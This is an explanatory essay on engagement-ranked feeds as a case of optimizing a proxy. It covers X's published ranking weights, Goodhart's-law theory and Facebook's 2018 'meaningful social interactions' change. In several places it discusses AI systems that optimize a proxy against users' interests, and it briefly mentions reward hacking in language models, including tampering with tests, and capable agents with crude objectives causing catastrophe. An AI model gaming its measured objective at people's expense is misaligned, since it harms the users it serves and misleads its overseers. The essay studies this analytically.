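# Recommender systems as evidence about optimizing a proxy objective

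## How feeds are ranked and what engagement stands in for

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Billions of people see the feeds that these systems fill on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (Twitter until 2023). Most recommender systems predict engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and watch time, and show each user the items that score highest. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a target that is harder to measure, such as what users would want on reflection. Writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, often cite feeds as an example of optimizing a proxy at the expense of the target. The strength of that example depends a lot on how the ranking works and whose target is being considered.

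The earliest recommender systems relied on people saying what they liked. In the mid-1990s GroupLens, which filtered posts on the discussion network Usenet, collected single-keystroke ratings from readers and predicted what each of them would rate highly. Netflix later did much the same with star ratings. But most people won't rate every film they watch, so designers turned to data that users produce anyway, like clicks and purchases, and by the mid-2000s Google News was personalizing from click histories. *Beyond Engagement*, the nonprofit Partnership on AI's account of a workshop it held in 2020, describes this history. The switch brought in far more data, but a click on a headline is only some evidence that the article is worth reading, and clickbait attracts clicks to articles that aren't.

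### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code, so outsiders can describe its feed better than any other. Twitter first released code in spring 2023 and described three stages, which mjtsai quotes in *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm*: gather candidate posts, rank them with a machine-learning model, then filter out things like posts from blocked accounts. The August 2026 version has the same basic structure. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an explanation of that code written with AI help, gives figures for these stages.

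When a user opens the app, X collects a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent ones from accounts the user follows, and others come from other accounts. A retrieval model finds the latter by matching posts against a numerical profile of the user, built partly from recent activity.

A second model then makes about sixty separate predictions about how the user will respond to every candidate post, but none about the post's quality or even its relevance. The predictions include how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost or report the post, copy its link, or follow, mute or block its author, and how many seconds the user will look at it.

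The system next turns these predictions into one number. The 2023 formula, as ideasmarkit (2023), in *Twitter Ranking Factors & Process 2023*, set it out, is a plain weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability that this user takes action 1 on this post, such as liking it, and w₁ is the weight on that action. X still uses a sum of this kind, then adjusts the scores. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, so that one prolific account can't fill the feed. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. X then selects 50 posts and shows 35 of them after a final round of visibility checks.

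The company can check its predicted probabilities against what users go on to do. It has to choose the weights, because engineers can't learn from any amount of click data that a reply is worth 27 times as much as a like.

Companies make that decision largely by A/B test, a randomized experiment on the live product. The company gives a random share of users a changed version, such as one that puts more weight on replies, and compares them with the remaining users after some days or weeks. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be noise must come from the change. If the change raises the metrics the company watches, the company releases it to everyone. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon list the usual metrics as clicks, time spent and daily active users.

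So feeds rely on two proxies. A score ranks the posts, and the company uses its metrics to choose the score. Arguments can spread without anyone at the company wanting more of them if giving replies more weight brought people back more often during a three-week test. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* also points out that platforms retune constantly. Any published set of weights therefore describes the ranking only at one point in time.

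### Two posts and the 2023 weights

The software vendor PostEverywhere has collected the weights that Twitter published in 2023. The weight was 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. It was −74 for negative feedback, such as tapping "not interested", and −369 for a report.

Suppose the feed has room for one of two posts. Post A is an acquaintance's photo of a new baby, which is easy to like but leaves little to add. Post B says anyone who reclines a seat on a plane is selfish. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and the weights are Twitter's.

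| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.068 | 4% | 0.540 |
| Reply the author engages with | 75 | 0.1% | 0.075 | 0.6% | 0.450 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.05% | −0.037 | 0.3% | −0.222 |
| **Score** | | | **0.226** | | **0.798** |

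Post B scores three and a half times as high as the baby post. Nearly all of B's points come from replies, so it ranks first even though the user is five times as likely to like the baby post and six times as likely to complain about the seat post.

The formula does heavily penalize posts that are likely to draw negative feedback. If the chance of negative feedback on B rose from 0.3% to just over 1%, B would fall level with A. The Knight First Amendment Institute considered the large penalty good news because users can improve their feeds by spending a little time on the "not interested" button. But companies at the Partnership on AI workshop reported that only one or two per cent of their users ever adjust a control.

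The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not the count of likes a post already has. JOPR explains that this is why people were wrong to announce, after the 2026 release, that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure they got by dividing the report weight (by then −234) by the like weight. Reports are also very rare, so their weight has to be huge before they affect the ranking at all. Replies are rarer than likes and need a large weight for the same reason, so a big reply weight is weak evidence that Twitter valued arguments. It does show that a post with an unusually high chance of replies had a large advantage, whatever the replies said.

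The 2023 weights were also less settled than the many guides to them suggest. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, values a reply at 27 reposts, twice the figure above, probably because it used the first version of the file. *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, from Landian News, describes the replacement weights, with replies at 13.5. Posts also had to get past an earlier filtering model, which took less compute and seems to have valued likes and replies in a different ratio, as pashanomics noticed in *Twitter Algorithm Review*.

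### What X has published since

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that in January 2026 X released new code built around a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that it had adapted from xAI's Grok-1. X had removed the hundreds of hand-designed inputs used in its 2023 system, but according to the notes it published with the code, the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagements. Researchers told Engadget that the release did little to help anyone understand how X works.

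A larger release followed on 13 August. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes X's stated aim of letting people find out whether the platform is limiting their reach and why they see particular posts. By then the public files contained actual weights, which had changed considerably. A like still had a weight of 0.5, but a reply had fallen to 5, and copying a post's link had a weight of 20. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, gives the weight for "Not interested" as −43.2.

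With just those August weights for likes, replies and "not interested", the baby post scores higher, 0.103 to 0.090. But X adds 15 to the reply weight when the author and the viewer follow each other and the post is an original, and in that case the seat post again scores higher, 0.690 to 0.178. Viewing time could also reverse the result. The Knight First Amendment Institute had praised the 2023 formula for apparently ignoring how long people pause on a post, reasoning that people can't help staring at trash they would never share. The August 2026 formula adds 0.004 points per predicted second of viewing. Taking the coefficients at face value, a little over three extra predicted seconds would put the seat post back ahead even without the mutual-follow bonus.

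In October Elon Musk, X's owner, announced changes that would make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies, as Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported. But the code that Mick read in early December still scores posts by weighted predictions of what users will do. By then the "not interested" penalty had taken five different values since August, growing to −55.72. The like weight had also risen, to 0.708, so the penalty measured in likes had shrunk slightly, from about 86 to 79.

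The more interesting change in that release is that X now labels posts that fish for replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies to these posts don't count in the ranking. Mick could not confirm that the rule is live, because one switch is missing from the public code. If it is live, X has decided that replies to these posts have no value even to the company itself.

### Whose target?

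A feed might rank a post about seat legroom first. The user argues about it for twenty minutes, scrolls past four ads, goes to bed annoyed, and opens the app at breakfast to see who answered. The post kept the user engaged but also annoyed them, so it is unclear whether the system failed.

Vendrov and Nixon argue that a feed should serve its users' "extrapolated volition", or what they would choose if they were better informed and had longer to think. Welfare is a slightly different standard, since someone may decide on reflection to follow a war closely and be miserable for it. Both standards concern the user, so for most purposes they can probably be grouped together as users' considered wishes and welfare.

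Effects on society are a separate target, because they fall on people who never saw the post. A feed can please its users and still leave a country more divided or worse informed, and a feed that upsets its users can benefit the public. One of the improvements that Vendrov and Nixon suggest is a feed that filters out text likely to make the user angry, but they note that it would also dampen justified anger, such as anger at a genocide or at the failure to prepare for Hurricane Katrina. Such a feed would be more pleasant for the user but would weaken a reaction the public needs.

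Engagement also stands in for company profit. The Partnership on AI observes that it fits business goals closely, because a service that nobody engages with has no users. This is true of subscription services as well as those funded by advertising, and even the BBC, a public broadcaster, relies on engagement for its recommendations. The fit isn't perfect, though, because a user who argues on an app every night may delete it months after an A/B test ends, and the test won't show that loss.

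Objective misspecification is a mismatch between the proxy a system optimizes and some stated target, so calling a feed misspecified only makes sense if the target is named. The same ranking weights can be about right for shareholders but badly wrong for users and society.

Whether the feed is an alignment failure depends on what the company intended. In the narrow sense, an AI system is misaligned when it pursues something its builders did not intend. If the company wanted engagement and got it, the system did what it was built to do. The company's interests conflict with its users', and the harm is real, like the pollution from a factory that is running as designed. But this is very weak evidence about how hard it is to give a powerful AI system the right goal, because nobody tried to. If the company set out to serve users, chose the best measure it could find and still got the seat post,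 the example is much stronger evidence. The remedies also differ, since better measurement helps a company that is trying to serve its users, while one that isn't needs regulation or competition.

Companies do say they are serving users. In a 2019 post on the blog of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, Twitter described its ranked timeline as more useful, informative and fun, and reported that surveys showed higher satisfaction and that people came back more often. By that account, the company's target is the same as the user's, and any gap between them is a failure by Twitter's own standard. Alignment can also be defined more broadly, as serving the interests of everyone a system affects, and then the feed is misaligned whatever the company intended. That seems a good way to use the word, but a feed that is misaligned in this sense shows that specifying goals is hard only if somebody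 was trying to specify the right one.

Vendrov and Nixon recognized that their case for aligned recommenders depended on explaining why companies don't already have them. They reasoned that either there is no money in it, it is very difficult, or the solution is a public good that each firm would rather someone else paid for. They bet on a mix of difficulty and public good, which would make the problem at least partly technical. They also gave about a 30% chance that their model of the situation was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis.

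### How feeds became an alignment example

Their 2019 essay is one of the early long discussions of feeds as an alignment problem. Its main argument is that popular recommenders are a good place to practise alignment, rather than that they do harm. They are suitable, the essay argues, because they use enormous computing power to optimize metrics that are only weakly correlated with what users care about. A feed that tried to follow people's real values would have to learn from human feedback and resist manipulation by intelligence agencies and marketers. Future AI systems will face the same problems, and because recommenders have billions of users, researchers would quickly find out what works.

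Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a general book on alignment, came out the same year. In September 2020 the Partnership on AI brought together 40 researchers, product managers, journalists and others to discuss "recommender alignment". The reading list included Russell's book and a new paper by Jonathan Stray, Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that connected alignment to the engineering of recommenders. The workshop's write-up also mentions Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to change its meaning once it becomes a goal. Most later uses of the recommender example rely on this law.

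Vendrov and Nixon also opened with the stronger claim that all this optimization had resulted in extremely addictive software, with side effects that included damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization. On 18 October 2021, after a commenter objected, they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms directly attributable to recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative". They said their main argument did not strongly depend on the paragraph about these harms.

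This is right for the practice-ground argument but holds less well for their estimate of the damage. They estimated that people spend about 100 million years' worth of time on these services every year, assumed that a better-aligned feed would make that time 1% better, and arrived at an annual loss of a million quality-adjusted life years (one such unit is a year lived in full health). The hours come from company figures, but the 1% is a guess. They called it conservative while allowing that the total could be a hundred times too high or too low, and they conceded that the evidence that might have supported the guess was weak.

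## What theory predicts when a proxy is optimized

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The popular version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither wording explains why the measure goes wrong. The reason matters for feeds because some reasons would mean that a company should stop trying to increase engagement, and others only that it should expect less benefit from doing so.

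### Four ways a measure goes wrong

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals the target plus some error, because picking the highest scores then selects for large errors as well as large targets. Suppose the value of posts to a user is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and engagement equals that value plus an independent error with the same distribution. A post that scores 4 on engagement then has an expected value of 2, and a post that scores 2 has an expected value of 1, so the feed should still show the post that scores 4. The company will overestimate how much good it is doing, but the user is still better off than with a random post.

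In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the target over the range where people have checked it but stops tracking it outside that range. Among people who use a video app for ten to forty minutes a day, those who watch longer may well enjoy it more. A system that gets people to watch for four hours a day has left that range, and the extra minutes probably replace sleep.

Causal Goodhart happens when a company raises the measure by a route that bypasses the target. If people choose a second video because they liked the first, watch time is evidence of liking. With autoplay, the next video starts by itself, so watch time goes up even if nobody likes the videos more. Ranking can have the same effect. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people chose among songs by unknown artists listed in order of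 earlier downloads. A few early downloads moved a song up the list, where more people found it, and identical setups produced different hits. Downloads partly reflected where a song had been on the list, and its quality, as rated by a control group, was a poor guide to its popularity.

Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own aims. Some are hostile from the start, like a propaganda outfit that games replies to spread its posts. In other cases the incentive creates the problem, as when a cook stretches a two-minute recipe video to ten minutes because the platform pays for watch time. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cases cobra effects, after a story (possibly untrue) that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

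The noise can do more damage than it does in the example with the bell curves. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome depends on the tails of the gap between the measure and the goal, that is, on how often the measure is wildly wrong. If the score is far too high for a few posts, a system that searches through enough candidates will find those posts and put them at the top. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful.

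*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the strong version is a plausible default for general-purpose AI because a proxy leaves out so many dimensions of human preferences. It also argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that none of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms implies that every proxy becomes harmful or that more optimization always hurts. This more careful view seems the better starting point for feeds, which mostly choose among existing posts rather than all possible posts.

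### A theorem about leaving things out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) asks when an incomplete objective makes people worse off than they were at the start. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. A machine's objective includes only some of these attributes, and the machine improves its score step by step for as long as it can. Resources are limited, so past some point the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

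They first show that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower a missing attribute further, use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

That need not be a disaster, since the floor might be quite comfortable. The main theorem therefore adds a condition called compactness, which loosely means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute, along with some technical assumptions, guarantee compactness. Under this condition, for any incomplete objective and any level of utility, however low, optimization will eventually push the person's utility down to that level or lower, provided that the floor of a missing attribute is low enough.

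"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in its objective. As the system optimizes this objective, total utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens when the objective includes any other pair of these goals.

A feed with ten slots shows the same pattern with whole numbers of items. Let g be the number of gripping items and u the number of useful ones. The proxy is g. The user's target is √g + √u, so a ninth gripping item adds less than a second one. The feed starts with one gripping item, five useful ones and four empty slots. The system fills the empty slots with gripping items, then starts replacing the useful ones.

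| Gripping items (the proxy) | Useful items | Empty slots | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.97 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

The proxy rises the whole way, so a company that watches only g can't tell that anything changed at five. The decline is also small at first. The user loses 0.47 in total when the first four useful items are replaced, and another 0.84 when the last one is replaced.

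The user ends up slightly worse off than at the start. If the feed had begun with four useful items instead of five, the target would have started at 3.00, and the user would have ended up better off. Neth argues more generally in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness doesn't guarantee that anyone ends up worse off, because a lower limit can stop the loss early. In the slot example, u cannot go below zero, so a full feed can never be worth less than 3.16. Neth also finds compactness too demanding, since it rules out any utility function with a lower limit, and a proxy can do harm even when utility has such a limit.

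Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. The slot example meets this condition when it starts with five useful items but not when it starts with four. The condition seems to measure the right thing, but it is awkward for the argument about feeds, because whether the theory predicts that ranking leaves users worse off then depends on how good their feed was before. The result also applies only in the long run, and Neth notes that it doesn't indicate how long that is.

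Real feeds violate several of the theorem's assumptions. Engagement partly reflects usefulness, because people click on useful posts too. A post can also be both gripping and useful, and a system that maximizes engagement would keep such posts.

The theorem also assumes a fixed objective, while X keeps changing its weights. This difference may matter less if a company uses the same A/B-test metrics to choose each new set of weights, because those metrics are then a fixed proxy and the weights are only a means of raising them.

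No feed optimizes its proxy to the limit. X's system, for instance, ranks only a few thousand candidates, using imperfect predictions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) suggests that such limits can be protective. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its objective contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want, but a sufficiently limited agent can improve on the present even with a crude objective. A bad proxy might therefore do some good in a weak recommender but not in a much stronger one.

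Finally, the people in the theorem cannot leave. Users of a feed can close the app.

### When more engagement means a happier user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a model in which users can leave but find it hard to. They assume that the company wants to make its users happy but can see only what they do. They compare the company to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

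The user in the model has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and its wishes count as what the user really wants. After each item, the impulsive self reacts first. If the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one before the reflective self can decide whether to continue.

Three properties of the content determine what happens. The value v is how much the reflective self gets from each item while still interested. The span q is the chance, after each item, that this interest continues. The moreishness p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. There is also W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. A visit then has two phases, one in which the user is getting something out of it and one in which the user is merely stuck. On average,

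items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and if the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away altogether.

If v = 2 and W = 1, a feed with a span of 0.8 and no moreishness gives the user five items and a net benefit of 5. The company then changes the content.

| Feed | Span q | Moreishness p | Items seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
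| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will stand | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two feeds both double engagement, from five items to ten. One doubles the user's benefit and the other reduces it to zero, but the company can't tell them apart by the length of visits. If the company makes the moreish feed any more moreish, the user quits, and engagement falls to zero after rising steadily.

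Moreishness isn't always bad, because people often value the content that hooks them. If each increase in p raises v by the same amount, the user's benefit climbs from 5 to about 6.5 as visits lengthen to around six items. It then falls to zero at about fourteen and a half items, where a company that maximizes engagement would stop. The slot example has a similar turning point, but this one comes from a conflict within the user rather than a shortage of slots.

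Kleinberg and colleagues proved that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, it must be either more moreish or longer-lasting but less valuable. Their example of long-lasting, low-value content is a series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. They also proved that maximizing engagement is close to ideal for the user if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. So in their model, whether maximizing engagement is good for the user depends on the available content, which differs between platforms and probably between users of the same one. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) generalizes the model to people whose intentions change between sessions, so someone could welcome a video as a break in one session but regret watching it in another.

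Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies supplement visit length by asking users how much time they had wanted to spend, or by checking whether longer visits come with fewer visitors. A company could also insert a suggested break. If many people leave at the break, impulse was probably keeping them on the feed.

Lerman argues that a system trained to predict behaviour will, by default, tend to learn users' quick emotional reactions rather than their considered judgements, because the reactions are more frequent and more consistent, and so easier to predict. This is plausible, but Lerman presents it as a framework for research, and it doesn't establish how strongly any actual feed makes users want more.

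The model also optimistically assumes that users foresee how a visit will go on average, so they never keep using an app that does them more harm than good. Someone who misjudges this, or who stays because all their friends are there, could be harmed more than they benefit. The model also omits everyone who is affected by the feed without using it.

Theory shows that a company that sincerely tries to serve its users can still make its feed worse for them if it judges the feed only by what they do.

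### Six claims and how to test them

Researchers disagree about how much these mechanisms have in common. John and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, see a "single core phenomenon" across biology, economics and AI, which they call proxy failure. They use the term when a proxy diverges from the goal, even if the proxy is still of some use. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several mechanisms, which suggests that the common name hides important differences. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes a similar point about the term "reward hacking", which for language models covers both tampering with a test and neglecting qualities that nobody measures.

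Both views can be correct, since different causes can produce similar effects. But evidence for one cause isn't evidence for another. Proof that creators write posts to attract replies, for example, wouldn't show that feeds change what users want. The argument from recommender systems therefore needs to be split into separate claims, each about a stated target.

The **divergence claim** is that the items a proxy selects serve the target worse than available alternatives. It holds for the ten-slot feed once the feed starts displacing useful items, and for the chip-like feed as soon as moreishness rises. A researcher could confirm the claim by ranking the same pool of posts in two ways for similar users and finding that the engagement ranking does worse on a measure such as users' considered ratings. Refuting it is harder, because even if the engagement ranking beats a chronological feed (posts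 from followed accounts, newest first), some third ranking might beat both. A convincing refutation would have to compare the engagement ranking with the best alternatives anyone can build.

The **turning-point claim** is that as optimization pressure on a proxy grows, the target first improves and then gets worse. Optimization pressure is how hard a system pushes the proxy up, through better models, more data or more search. Comparing two feeds can't test this claim, because a test needs at least three levels of pressure on the same proxy and a measurement of the target at each. Someone who measured the ten-slot feed only at the start and the end would see the target go from 3.24 to 3.16 and conclude that ranking hardly mattered. A rise followed by a fall would confirm the claim. A steady rise would count against it over the range tested, and so would a fall from the start, although that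 fall would support divergence. Neth cites experiments that found the predicted curve in reward models, which learn from human judgements and then provide the score used to train another model, but those experiments don't show whether feeds follow the same curve.

The **creator-adaptation claim** is that people who supply content change it to score well on the proxy. It comes from adversarial Goodhart, since neither the theorem nor Kleinberg's model includes creators. An ordinary A/B test will miss the effect because it splits the viewers, and creators post the same things to both groups. Better evidence would come from counting what people post, not what the feed shows, before and after a ranking change on a known date. If the weight on replies tripled and posts designed to attract replies became no more common, that would be evidence against the claim. Adaptation isn't necessarily harmful.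 Some creators may respond by making better videos, so researchers also have to assess the quality of what creators make.

The **user-change claim** is that a system raises its score by changing what users want or believe. Both formal models hold users' wants fixed, and Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation to future work. The claim is closer to causal Goodhart, with the user being changed, and to the loop Lerman describes, in which behaviour becomes training data and the trained system shapes later behaviour. A good test would randomly assign users to different feeds for some months, then put everyone on the same feed and check whether the groups' wants or beliefs still differed. It would also have to show that the change raised engagement, because a feed could change people's beliefs, as a newspaper does, without raising engagement. A large, long study that found no lasting difference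 would be good evidence against the claim.

The **severity claim** is that losses on the target become large if optimization continues. Of the claims about feed users, this one has the least theoretical support. The theorem requires a very low floor, and the users in Kleinberg's model leave before the harm outweighs the benefit. The claim is more plausible for society, because an app can affect people who have never used it, and they can't avoid those effects by quitting. The claim would be confirmed if losses were large compared with having no feed and grew as the systems improved. Losses that levelled off while optimization pressure kept rising would count against it.

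The **correction claim** is that changing the objective can repair the divergence without sacrificing more than the operator will accept. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell partly support this with a proof that regularly updating the objective to cover whatever matters most at the moment brings steady improvement, if the machine wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. In the slot example, this rule favours gripping items until there are five of each kind and then gives no reason to continue. Neth objects that following the rule requires measuring every attribute and how much it matters, when people use proxies because they can't do that. Neth more modestly suggests stopping when things start getting worse, but the harm may take a while to show.

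None of this theory includes an operator that loses money by fixing its objective. To confirm the correction claim, a company would have to change its objective, show that the target improved, and keep the change after seeing how much money it lost. If every effective fix costs more than companies will pay, the claim is false.

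## Facebook's 2018 change of ranking objective in its own documents

In January 2018 Facebook gave its main feed, the News Feed, a new objective called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the change would strengthen people's ties with friends and family and improve their well-being. If it made the feed worse for them, Facebook failed by its own standard. Outsiders know a fair amount about what happened because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave US regulators and Congress more than 1,300 internal documents in 2021.

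### Why Facebook changed the objective

Hagey and Horwitz describe two motives for the change in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the Wall Street Journal article that broke the story. The motive Zuckerberg announced was based on research that found passive consumption, especially of video, was worse for people than interacting with each other. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook and presented it as worth making anyway.

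In memos and training videos, staff discussed the other motive, a fear that users would eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had all fallen during 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. A data scientist later wrote that Facebook's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that video and other professional content was part of the cause.

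One employee said in a training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. If so, the same change could serve both motives, helping users and the business. But Facebook still had to decide how much a comment should count relative to a like when ranking posts.

### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook settled the weights in just over a month, basing them partly on what users said they valued and partly on what would get them to post more. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, explains the method from an internal note of December 2017. The company asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments that gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write.

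For the first half of 2018, Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text 5 points, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30 points. It then multiplied the points by a figure for closeness, which was 0.5 for people whose only connection was a shared group and 0.3 for strangers.

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so "You should be ashamed of yourself" qualified and "Congratulations!" didn't. Even from a stranger, the insult earned 9 points, as much as nine likes at full value. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society noted that Facebook didn't appear to have asked users about the content of posts or comments, only about types of interaction.

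The survey answers influenced the formula. Users cared more about who responded to them than about how, and the closeness multipliers reflect that. But Facebook gave reshares with text the top weight, even though many users put a low value on having their posts reshared. Those users saw a reshare as a conversation between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* reconstructs how the feed used these points. As on X, the system added up weighted predictions of the viewer's responses. It then adjusted the total for how close the viewer was to the poster. The Institute considers this adjustment a deliberate attempt to favour friends over brands even if that reduced short-term engagement, which counts in favour of Facebook's sincerity. But Facebook used the same proxy, MSI, both to rank posts and as one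 of its metrics for judging changes to the feed.

### What the company's researchers found

By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. Tests in August 2018 showed that people were spending less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but that the fall in comments had slowed and daily use had mostly improved. According to a November 2019 research note quoted by Metz, revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds both rose. The two findings may be compatible, because time in the feed is only part of total time on Facebook, but if revenue rose, the company seems to have sacrificed less by making the change.

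The gains did not last everywhere. By April 2018 MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook had chosen 11 countries for a mix of MSI and more video. In early 2019, about a year after the change, the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions, or visits to the app, which the company also wanted.

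Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, after the change, and many said the quality of their feeds had dropped. They found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, but Hagey and Horwitz report that the emphasis on reshares and comments outweighed this benefit.

These surveys support the divergence claim, but not strongly, because people can tire of a feed for reasons unrelated to ranking. A better test would put the same questions to a holdout group, which is a set of users the company keeps on an older version to measure the effect of a change. Facebook had such a group, as Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list a leaked document called "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout" in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. But Hagey and Horwitz don't mention any comparison when they report that users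 were unhappy.

Facebook's researchers wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares," so a formula that weights reshares heavily will tend to show people more of that content. In 2020 Facebook cut the top reshare weight from 30 to 1.5 but kept the weight on comments high. The Knight First Amendment Institute suspects that this fix also backfired by favoring posts that bait people into commenting, but it had no later documents that would let it check.

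### Publishers and parties

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing with each other about race or criticizing BuzzFeed for writing the post. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals were struggling. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

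BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, so Peretti had a reason to complain whether or not his diagnosis was right. But a Facebook researcher looked into it that November and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, as did links to other popular publishers. This doesn't prove that angry comments cause clicks, since a shocking article may attract both, but the distinction matters little to a publisher deciding what to write next.

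Political parties had similar complaints. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported on a trip to the European Union. One Polish party's social media team had estimated that the 2018 change shifted its posts from half positive and half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works".

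A party that has become more negative would probably rather blame Facebook than itself, so outside evidence is valuable. The Washington Post (2021) commissioned an analysis of the main Polish parties' public posts, which found that negative posts became more likely to get many shares after 2018. Before then, a mix of positive and negative posts had done well. The parties' own posts fit less well with the claim that Facebook's change made them more negative. Civic Platform, one of the two biggest parties, had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and its rival Law and Justice became more positive on its main page after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, and Dominik Batorski, whose firm did the analysis, said that much of the parties' online fighting happens elsewhere.

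Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local party pages in the United States. Engagement with Republican pages jumped on Facebook by autumn 2018 but not on Twitter, which makes national politics a somewhat less likely explanation than something Facebook did. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they couldn't tell what that was without seeing the algorithm.

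The incentive to post negative material therefore seems real, and at least some publishers and parties felt it. This moderately supports the creator-adaptation claim. The 80% figure is one unnamed team's estimate of its own behaviour and doesn't measure what parties in general did.

### Downstream MSI

When ranking a post for someone, Facebook's system also estimated how likely other people were to comment on the post or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. This part of the score, which Facebook called downstream MSI, had little to do with the person looking at the feed.

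Suppose a woman never comments on anything but has a dozen cousins who would argue about an article on vaccines if she shared it. Downstream MSI, one part of the ranking score, would raise the article's score for her because of her cousins' expected reactions, even if she would much rather see something else.

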